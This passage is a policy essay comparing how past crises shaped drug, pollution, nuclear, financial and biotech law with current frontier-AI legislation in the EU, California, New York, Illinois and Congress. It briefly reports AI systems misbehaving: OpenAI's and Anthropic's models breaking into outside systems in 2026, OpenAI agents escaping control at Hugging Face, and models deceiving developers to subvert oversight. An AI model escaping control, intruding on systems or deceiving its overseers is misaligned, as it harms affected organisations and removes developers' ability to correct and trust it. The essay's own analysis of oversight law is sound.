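Solove and Richards (2010) conclude in *Prosser's Privacy Law* that Prosser gave privacy law much more standing but made it less able to adapt, because he fixed it in four narrow categories of tort with no guiding idea. A company that compiles an accurate file on a customer and never publishes it may commit none of these torts. When computers made such files common, the officials who wrote the 1973 privacy principles largely bypassed the torts. A new legal category can thus become outdated too, and the next reformers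 then have to work around it.

### Medicines, 1906 to 1962

The US Food and Drugs Act of 1906 mainly regulated labels. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* reports that in 1916 government chemists tested Clark Stanley's snake-oil liniment and found mostly mineral oil. Stanley paid a $20 fine. The act required some truth about a drug's contents, but a company could still legally sell a poisonous drug.

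In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that patients with throat infections had taken safely as tablets. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that 71 adults and 34 children died.

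Nearly all of the 239 field inspectors and chemists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) searched for the remaining bottles. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how one of them found a bottle on a man's grave, where his family had left it by custom. The FDA recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons, but its legal basis for seizing them was flimsy. Massengill had called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, but it had none. If the label had said "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to seize it.

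A bill to replace the 1906 act had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's history. President Roosevelt signed it about eight months after the deaths became known. The deaths also led Congress to add a section requiring manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The FDA's history calls this "pre-market approval", which slightly overstates the requirement. Under the 1938 act, a company could start selling if the agency did nothing for 60 days, according to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012).

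The next change began in 1959, when Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on high drug prices and extravagant advertising. In the summer of 1962, Americans learned about thalidomide, a sedative that Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* links to birth defects in more than 10,000 children in 46 countries. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve it because the safety evidence was poor. But the company seeking approval had already sent it to 1,200 American doctors, and 17 babies in the United States were born with deformities.

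Kefauver added provisions drafted by the FDA to his bill, and both houses passed it unanimously that October. Companies now needed the FDA's explicit approval and had to prove that a drug worked. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so requiring proof of effectiveness addressed Kefauver's original complaint about advertising better than it addressed the disaster. Kingdon's theory predicts this sort of mismatch, because advocates attach proposals they already have to whatever problem the public is worried about.

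### Pollution, from neighbours to a national limit

For centuries, a landowner who suffered from a neighbour's smoke could sue for nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the use of land. *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970) shows how little such a suit could achieve. New York's highest court agreed that dust from a cement plant was a nuisance, but it would not close a plant that had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people. It let the company keep operating once it had paid the neighbours $185,000 for all past and future damage. The judges added that they should not try to set air pollution policy as a by-product of a private lawsuit. Nuisance law is even less suited to a city's smog, because thousands of chimneys and cars each contribute a little.

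In December 1969 Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act, which made federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects before starting them. A year later President Nixon set up the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), largely out of offices moved from other departments, and signed a Clean Air Act that required the agency to set maximum concentrations of common pollutants in outdoor air. If a city's air exceeds one of these limits, the state has to plan reductions, even if no victim sues and no single polluter is responsible.

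Popular histories give much of the credit for federal environmental law to an oil spill off Santa Barbara in January 1969 and a fire on the polluted Cuyahoga River in Cleveland that June. The fire did roughly $50,000 of damage. A 1952 fire on the same river had done more than $1 million of damage without leading to a federal statute. In 1948 smog had killed 20 people in Donora, Pennsylvania, and Congress took seven years to respond, mainly with money for research. The public mood was very different by 1969, and that probably mattered more than the size of the fire.

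Birkland's *After Disaster* offers a cleaner test by comparing earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill in Alaska in 1989 ended 14 years of deadlock over oil-spill legislation, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had less concrete results. In Birkland's account, the results differed because the damage in Alaska was highly visible, while the nuclear accident's effects were intangible and nuclear politics was already polarised.

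### Nuclear energy, 1946 and 1957

Congress acted fastest on nuclear energy. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946, less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. Older laws already covered explosives, patents and military secrets, but the new act went much further. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, it created "a virtual Government monopoly" under a five-member Atomic Energy Commission and did not allow private commercial use. Information about making atomic weapons became secret as soon as anyone produced it, including private scientists with no government contract.

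A strict law was easier to write because no private nuclear industry existed to oppose it. The government already owned the factories and employed most of the experts, so a monopoly preserved much of the wartime arrangement.

The same period did not produce international control of nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several describe the late 1940s as a rare period in which governments seriously considered handing a technology to an international organisation. The American proposal, the Baruch Plan, failed, partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance.

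In 1954 Congress allowed private nuclear power and, as the NRC's *History* records, gave the Atomic Energy Commission the job of both promoting the industry and regulating its safety. Utilities still mostly stayed out because they could not get affordable insurance, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) counts among the reasons for the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The act capped the total payout for an accident at $560 million, with private insurers paying $60 million and the government up to $500 million. A government study the same year had estimated that the worst accident might do $7 billion of property damage, so the capped payout would have covered 8 percent of that damage.

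*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) credits the cap on nuclear liability with ensuring quick compensation but points out that it does nothing to reduce the risk of an accident. Congress created a separate legal category for nuclear accidents at least partly to protect the companies that might cause them.

### Finance, from single banks to the system

Before 2008, supervisors mainly asked whether each bank could survive its own losses. Suppose ten banks each have $100 billion of assets and $8 billion of capital, the part that belongs to the owners. The rules require capital of at least 8 percent of assets. Mortgage bonds fall in price and every bank loses $3 billion, leaving each with $5 billion of capital and $97 billion of assets. To get back to 8 percent without raising new capital, each bank has to sell $34.5 billion of assets and use the proceeds to repay debt.

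Buyers can probably absorb the sale if one bank does this. But if all ten do it at once, they put $345 billion of assets on the market, prices fall again, and each bank loses more money by obeying the rule. This is systemic risk in the financial sense, the risk that one failure spreads through the system, and a supervisor who looks at one bank at a time can easily miss it.

The danger was known before 2008. In 1984 the American government rescued a large bank, Continental Illinois, for fear that its failure would spread. But the law changed substantially only after the crisis of 2007–08, which wiped out more than $2 trillion of asset value, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026). The Dodd-Frank Act followed in July 2010, 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. It created a Financial Stability Oversight Council,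 made up mainly of the heads of existing regulators. The council can put a firm that isn't a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the firm's failure could threaten the whole financial system. International regulators also began to score the largest banks on their importance to that system, and banks that score above a threshold must hold extra capital.

The new category was harder to use than to create. The council placed four nonbank firms, all insurers or lenders, under this supervision. MetLife persuaded a judge to overturn its listing in 2016, and the council had released the other three by the end of 2018.

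### Genetic engineering, with and without a new law

In July 1974 a group of prominent biologists asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they might produce a dangerous microbe. After a conference at Asilomar in California, the National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines in 1976 for the laboratories it funded. Congress considered several bills but passed none. In 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework, which divided the products of genetic engineering among existing agencies under existing statutes. Under the framework, regulators were to judge a product regardless of how it was made.

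Some of the results were odd. The FDA regulated a fast-growing salmon as a new animal drug, reasoning that the added DNA changed how the fish's body worked. The Department of Agriculture regulated many engineered crops under its authority over plant pests, because developers often used DNA from a bacterium that infects plants. In 2016 it decided that a mushroom edited by a newer method did not need its permission, because the mushroom contained no such DNA. But American agencies covered most products, and no engineered crop has caused a catastrophe. Dickinson and others who trust existing law can fairly cite this record, although it may only show that the danger was smaller than the biologists had feared.

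In 1990 the European Community, the EU's predecessor, adopted two directives that applied to organisms because of how scientists had altered their genes, and required official consent before anyone released one. Neither Europe nor the United States had suffered a disaster involving such organisms, and both had much the same scientific evidence. But the Community's member states were starting to write different rules, which gave it a reason to legislate that the United States lacked. It adopted the directive on releases under its power to harmonise national rules for the single market, as the EU later did with the AI Act.

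### How long each law took

The table measures two intervals for each law, one from an early warning and one from the last prominent event before the law passed.

| New law | Early warning | Last event before it | Time since warning | Time since event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York privacy statute, 1903 | Warren and Brandeis, 1890 | Court ruling against Roberson, 1902 | 13 years | Under 1 year |
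| Drug safety, 1938 | Reform bill, 1933 | Sulfanilamide deaths, 1937 | 5 years | 8 months |
| Drug effectiveness, 1962 | Kefauver's hearings, 1959 | Thalidomide news, July 1962 | 3 years | 3 months |
| Clean Air Act, 1970 | Donora smog, 1948 | Santa Barbara and Cuyahoga, 1969 | 22 years | Under 2 years |
| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, 1939 | Hiroshima, 1945 | 7 years | 1 year |
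| Nuclear liability cap, 1957 | Private plants allowed, 1954 | None | 3 years | – |
| Systemic risk, 2010 | Continental Illinois, 1984 | Lehman Brothers, 2008 | 26 years | 22 months |
| Genetic engineering, Europe, 1990 | Biologists' letter, 1974 | None | 16 years | – |
| Genetic engineering, United States | Biologists' letter, 1974 | None | No new statute | – |

Warnings took from three to 26 years to produce a law, but every law that followed a prominent event came within two years of it. This seems to support Birkland strongly, though the gaps in the last column are short partly because anyone looking back from a law will pick out an event that came shortly before it. If Congress had passed the Clean Air Act in 1950, historians would credit the Donora smog. The starting points are also debatable, and counting the privacy torts as complete only with Prosser would give 70 years instead of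 13.

### Disasters, numbers and experts

Legislators adopted the New York privacy statute, the liability cap and the European directives without a disaster to prompt them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that many industries introduced serious outside oversight only after people had died, but it also gives the example of American aviation, whose leaders championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought aeroplanes needed federal safety standards to reach their full commercial potential. The utilities similarly wanted the liability cap. Disaster seems to matter most when an industry resists regulation, as drug makers and oil companies did, and less when it wants a law or has not yet formed.

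Having a measurable quantity helped officials administer these laws more than it helped legislators pass them. The EPA can compare a city's air with a limit, and a bank supervisor can calculate a ratio. But New York's legislators had nothing to measure in 1903 and based their law on consent, while the European directives relied on the method of production. Compute thresholds give AI law something to measure, but they measure what goes into a model rather than the harm it may cause.

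In nearly every case, experts were in place before the law was passed. The FDA already had chemists and inspectors at work in 1937, and central banks had studied financial panics for generations. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a crisis leads to better rules when institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist, and they want governments to give AI safety institutes formal powers now for use in an emergency. Their advice is sensible, but an expert body can also make a new statute seem unnecessary. NIH's guidelines reassured many people about genetic engineering, which is probably part of the reason Congress did not pass a statute on it.

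### The dangers that got no law

In almost all of these examples, a legislature eventually wrote a new law, and studying only such cases can mislead. Suppose experts warned of 60 dangers over a century, 36 of them led to a visible disaster, and legislators wrote new laws for six, all among those 36. Someone who studied only the six would find a disaster before every law and might conclude that disasters produce laws, even though only one disaster in six led to a new law.

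Many harmful events lead to little new law. DeLeo and colleagues note that school shootings in the United States get a great deal of attention but seldom lead to policy change, because rival groups rush to explain each one in their own terms. A single event also tends to change policy less than several events together. In 2017 the WannaCry malware infected more than 200,000 computers within a day and did around $8 billion of damage worldwide. Wilkinson and colleagues found that Britain improved its arrangements for cyberattacks as a result, but that very little international regulation followed, because no international body had authority over the problem.

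Tobacco shows how long an industry can delay a new legal category. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes how demands for more evidence helped delay regulation of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. The US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. In the 1990s the FDA tried to regulate cigarettes under its existing powers over drugs, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never given it that authority. Congress granted it in 2009, 45 years after the Surgeon General's report. By then smoking had killed millions of Americans, but the deaths were neither sudden nor concentrated in one place, so they did not meet Birkland's definition.

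### What AI shares with the earlier cases

Advocates of AI licensing most often compare AI with medicines. *Certified Safe* (2024) likens frontier AI to drug development in the 1930s, when the government left safety largely to the companies. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) adds that drug companies have a strong reason to obey the FDA because they can't sell anything without its approval, whereas a rich technology company can treat fines as a normal expense.

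Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, are more doubtful. They write that the FDA's system depends on the regulator being able to identify the product, usually a molecule, and the firm responsible for it. The regulator must also know which injuries to look for, such as liver damage, how to estimate their likelihood, and when a test is taking place. Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly because the product is hard to define, several companies may share in building one system, and nobody has a reliable list of the possible harms. Tests can also happen without a regulator observing them, as OpenAI's hacking test did in July 2026. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out an approval system, and expect that better testing and experience with other AI rules could overcome some of the difficulties.

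American officials have since come closer to such a system than the 1930s comparison suggests. Under a 2026 White House order, they evaluated some frontier models before release. In July 2026, the libertarian Cato Institute complained that outsiders did not know what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. The FDA largely avoids this problem by publishing what a drug trial has to show.

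The nuclear comparison rests mainly on the scale of the possible harm and the mixture of civilian and military uses. Hatz also notes that software is much harder to track than uranium, that AI develops faster, and that private companies lead the work, whereas the government controlled nearly all nuclear work in 1946. Warnings about AI had reached Congress by September 2026, but there was still nothing like the agreement about danger that followed Hiroshima. Hatz argues that the comparison remains useful because there are also lessons in policies that failed or could not work for software. However, nuclear policy is only one case, and luck played a large part in it.

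*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes copying the nuclear insurance scheme for AI. Under the Price-Anderson Act, whose coverage has grown since 1957, private insurers now cover roughly the first $500 million of a nuclear accident and the industry collectively covers the next $13 billion, with the government behind them. Under an AI version, the government could demand better security in return for its backing. But the two private layers would pay for less than 2 percent of the hypothetical $1 trillion catastrophe used earlier to illustrate liability. The rest would fall on taxpayers or go unpaid, because even the nuclear act only requires Congress to consider what to do about damage above the cap.

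AI resembles finance in that many firms depend on a few suppliers, so one failure could spread widely. The EU's AI Act also uses the phrase "systemic risk", though it means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Wilkinson and colleagues think governments cooperated after the 2008 financial crisis partly because every major economy suffered at once and economists understood how the damage had spread. An AI accident might meet neither condition, particularly if the developer held most of the evidence.

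The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 are the closest so far to a focusing event for loss of control. They prompted at least one bill and a policy conference in August, which LawAI (2026) co-hosted. They fit Birkland's definition only moderately well. They were sudden and revealed a possible future harm, but they did little damage, affected only a handful of organisations, and became known to the public only after the companies had learned of them.

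A different shock may well come first. Bracy (2026), in *AI risks are here*, reports on a conference panel that considered cyberattacks, failures of critical infrastructure and harm to children. The moderator, Simon MacDougall, said that the biggest event is not always the one that brings regulation, and Gill Whitehead of Oxford University said that society has a "very low tolerance for harm to children". If another death linked to a chatbot creates the next opportunity to legislate, the proposals available will mostly be stricter versions of the laws on companion chatbots, and a developer's internal models could remain as lightly regulated as before.

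## How AI-specific risk entered bills and statutes

A few laws apply to a developer's internal models. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules about dangers specific to the most capable models, with duties that begin before anyone is hurt. Congress considered several such bills in 2026 but had enacted none by early December.

### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

Most of the EU's AI Act follows product-safety law, but its chapter on general-purpose models introduces the category of systemic risk. A systemic risk comes from a model's "high-impact capabilities" and can spread through the products built on the model. It must also affect the EU market significantly, either through the model's reach or through harm to something like public health or security. The definition sets no number of deaths, so officials mostly look at the amount of computation used in training.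 The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is less capable than the figure suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold.

Developers in this tier must test their models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Independent experts wrote the details in the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025. Under the code's safety chapter, every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signing is voluntary, but following the code is the easiest way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused,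 and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

The act is weaker on internal use. It has a research exemption, which OpenAI might rely on after the Hugging Face break-in. An explanatory passage also says that the duties on models should not apply to a developer's purely internal processes if those processes aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. A model that only writes code for its own successor might qualify for this exclusion.

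### California's vetoed bill and its successor

California nearly enacted a stricter law first, Senate Bill 1047, which legislators passed in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. The computing threshold came from an executive order that President Biden had signed in 2023, when no known model had reached it. Developers would have needed the ability to shut a model down completely, and would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, or using it internally for anything except training or testing it.

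Governor Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047. He objected that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the models it covered, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. Meeting the second objection would have moved the bill back towards the older method of regulating uses. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and legislators cited their work when they passed Senate Bill 53 a year later. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the nation's first frontier AI safety law and SB 1047 a stricter version of it.

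Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
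- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Even this new category depends partly on old crimes. It also leaves out a gradual loss of human influence, which involves no single incident.

SB 53 replaced the duty of reasonable care with duties to publish and report. A developer with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model it uses internally will evade oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public can't see these summaries.

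SB 53 doesn't say how safe a model has to be. A California State Assembly analysis made the same point about an earlier draft, which only required developers to explain whether and how they managed the risks. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so the law works rather like deception law and puts few limits on a company that promises little. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

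California requires a developer to report a loss of control within 15 days, but only if it killed or injured someone. Another California State Assembly analysis records that late amendments limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. A model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls can count without an injury, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents injured nobody at Hugging Face, and it is debatable whether they deceived OpenAI in that sense, so California might receive no report if the same thing happened again.

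### New York and Illinois

When Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The act then covered harms of at least 100 deaths or $1 billion, and developers that had spent $100 million on computation (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It takes California's definitions nearly word for word.

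New York's version is stricter in some respects. The New York State Senate's text of the amendment gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office, funded by large developers, in the Department of Financial Services and lets that office add reporting duties by rule. A large developer can't operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that names its owners and contacts. But the amendment has no section on whistleblowers.

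Illinois followed in early July with Senate Bill 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the law closely tracks the other two laws' definitions and thresholds and also bars cities and counties from regulating AI. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, which no other state requires, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the audits need not begin until January 2028.

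| Text | Who has the main duties | Harm that defines the risk | Loss of control | Internal use | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates | No fixed number | Yes, under the code | Disputed | Assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
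| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Mass casualties or $500 million | Partly, as crimes by a model with limited oversight | Yes | Reasonable care; ability to shut down; audits | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% |
| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | Yes, but reportable only if someone is hurt | Yes | Publish and follow a framework; report within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
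| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California | Yes | As in California, but report within 72 hours; file ownership details | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315, Illinois (from January 2027) | Close to California | Close to California | Close to California | Close to California | Similar, plus yearly audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

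The state fines are small. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion would pay California at most 0.002 percent of that for one violation, while the EU could fine it 3 percent. Bad publicity may deter such a company more than a state fine does.

### What these laws still borrow

AI-specific risk is a new category in law, but most of the rules for handling it come from cybersecurity, employment law and finance. Companies have had to report data breaches since California passed the first such law in 2002. Since 2017, New York's Department of Financial Services has required banks and insurers to report a cyberattack within 72 hours of determining that it happened. The department's AI office will apply the same deadline in very similar words.

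A break-in is usually easier to recognise than a loss of control over a model. One of OpenAI's teams noticed the agents' messages in late May, weeks before the company's leaders understood what the messages meant. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72-hour deadline can also start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company gains less by not following up a warning.

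California put its AI whistleblower rules in the Labor Code. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their firing, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Older whistleblower laws shift the burden of proof in the same way. The new protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who discovers a problem in someone else's project has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. This leaves a gap, because much of what is dangerous about a frontier model may be legal.

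Audits come from finance, where an accountant compares a company's books with standards set by outsiders. No such standards exist yet for frontier safety, so an AI auditor mostly checks whether a developer has done what its own framework promised. The developer also pays the auditor, as Enron paid Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts while earning about as much from consulting for the company as from auditing it. An audit can still reveal that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run, which the attorney general would otherwise learn only from an insider.

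### Frontier models below the threshold

The three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer.

Some of the most capable models in the world are therefore not legally frontier models in California. Anthropic is still a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started to train, any model above SB 53's compute threshold. But the law requires the framework, the release report and incident reports only for frontier models, so a Claude model trained with, say, 8 × 10^25 operations would need none of them. SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents involving such models. Its whistleblower section does apply, because it covers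 catastrophic risks from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes. The model would also exceed the EU's lower threshold.

Anthropic publishes long safety reports anyway, so the gap may have made little difference so far. A developer that didn't want to publish could try to stay below the threshold, which gets easier every year as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that they become about six times more efficient annually. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 operations with about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later, and with 2.8 × 10^24 a year after that, which is below even the EU's threshold.

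Legislators still have good reasons to count computation. A developer knows roughly how much computation a model will use before training begins, while nobody can be sure of the model's abilities until it exists. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027, and annually after that, whether to change the definition. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them and whether outsiders can check. Computation does well on the first criterion but evidently badly on the second, since Kaplan says public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high.

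Spending on AI development would be easier to verify than computation, because it can be checked in a company's accounts. A law could apply to every general-purpose model from a company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI, regardless of how much computation the model used. The law would cover some harmless small models, but the extra paperwork would fall on companies that can afford it. Neither a spending threshold nor a computation threshold would cover a cheap, dangerous model from a small company.

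### From a 269-page draft to the FRONTIER Act

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4, 2026. The draft had separate titles on frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. The frontier AI title resembled SB 53 but set fines of up to $1 million a day. The draft would also have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

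Seven weeks later the same two members introduced a much shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which kept only the frontier rules and strengthened them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out three tiers. Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell a new Commerce Department official about critical incidents. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would also need a published framework and a yearly audit. Those that had spent $10 billion would have to hire a licensed verification body, with access to their unredacted records, to judge whether they had reduced the risks enough.

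Two provisions of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) go well beyond the state laws. The first would treat any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical incident, even if nobody is hurt, so a developer would have to report an escape like OpenAI's if the model was above the threshold. The second would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable on a new finding, and the developer could challenge either in court. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day.

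The compute threshold is a serious flaw because the Commerce Department could raise it by regulation but not lower it. That made sense if legislators expected ordinary models to grow past the threshold, but Kaplan's statement suggests some models that warrant regulation already fall below it.

After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models and hold a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). In September, the last action in LegiScan's record was still the bill's July 23 referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, each to consider the parts within its jurisdiction (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Based on King's study of House committees, one would expect this split.

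### The September warnings

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, quit the industry and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also gave up his Anthropic shares. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that two current Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed that human extinction was possible. SB 53's new whistleblower rules would not have protected Coxon, because they cover reports to officials and certain colleagues, and he made his statement to the public.

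That Saturday Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk said within hours that they agreed (eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026)). Dozens of members of Congress called for action. Ten members from both parties, including Trahan and Obernolte, wrote to the House leadership on September 16. They called the recent incidents warning shots and pointed out that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026)).

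The House had four working days left before a six-week recess for the midterm elections. Speaker Johnson opposed emergency legislation, and President Trump was dismissing the alarm as a hoax. The AI bill that Johnson scheduled concerned data centres. Some Democrats were also unconvinced. The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually undermine the credibility of whoever makes them. Several members wanted a special committee on AI, but others privately objected that it might intrude on existing committees' jurisdiction.

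The warnings did help bills that already existed. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on their 2025 bill, which would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. They wrote in their letter that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (quoted by Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, promoted their bill to require a "kill switch" in powerful models. On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

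| Proposal | What it would do | Last known step |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Frontier rules, with titles on jobs, cybersecurity and research | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Frameworks, audits, licensed verifiers, emergency orders | Sent to two House committees, July 2026 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal (S. 2938) | Federal testing of advanced AI | Sponsors requested a vote, September 2026 |
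| Lieu–Moran | Kill switch; power for Homeland Security to order shutdowns | Introduced July 2026; sponsors sought support in September |
| Thune–Klobuchar | Details not public | Under negotiation, September 2026 |
| Sanders–Casar | Ban on superintelligence, pause in advanced AI, new federal department | Introduced September 2026 |

None of these has become law. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the Congress elected in the midterms could bring a federal standard but won't end the mixture of state laws. The president could also veto any bill that Congress passes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) thinks this threat could steer members towards lighter rules, which he would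 welcome.

### Preemption, vagueness and cost

Preemption has divided supporters of frontier laws more than anything else. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting, and its sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Roll Call reported in September that the preemption would last three years, though the sponsors' summary gives no end date. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the broader preemption in the June draft a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum.

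The exchange looks better in the July bill because most of its duties are tougher than the states', although the threshold of 10^26 operations weakens it somewhat. If capable models keep falling below that threshold, states could not extend the duties to them and the Commerce Department could not lower the figure, so only Congress could address the problem. The June draft also had a section on whistleblowers, but the summary of the July bill lists none.

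Hochul's complaint about vagueness applies to the federal bills too. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody can calculate that risk, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and developers would have reason to hire the more lenient one. The bill requires the government to revoke a verifier's license if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix. That should discourage leniency, though a revocation might come too late. The Sanders–Casar bill has a similar problem. It would outlaw both superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that this would criminalise today's AI.

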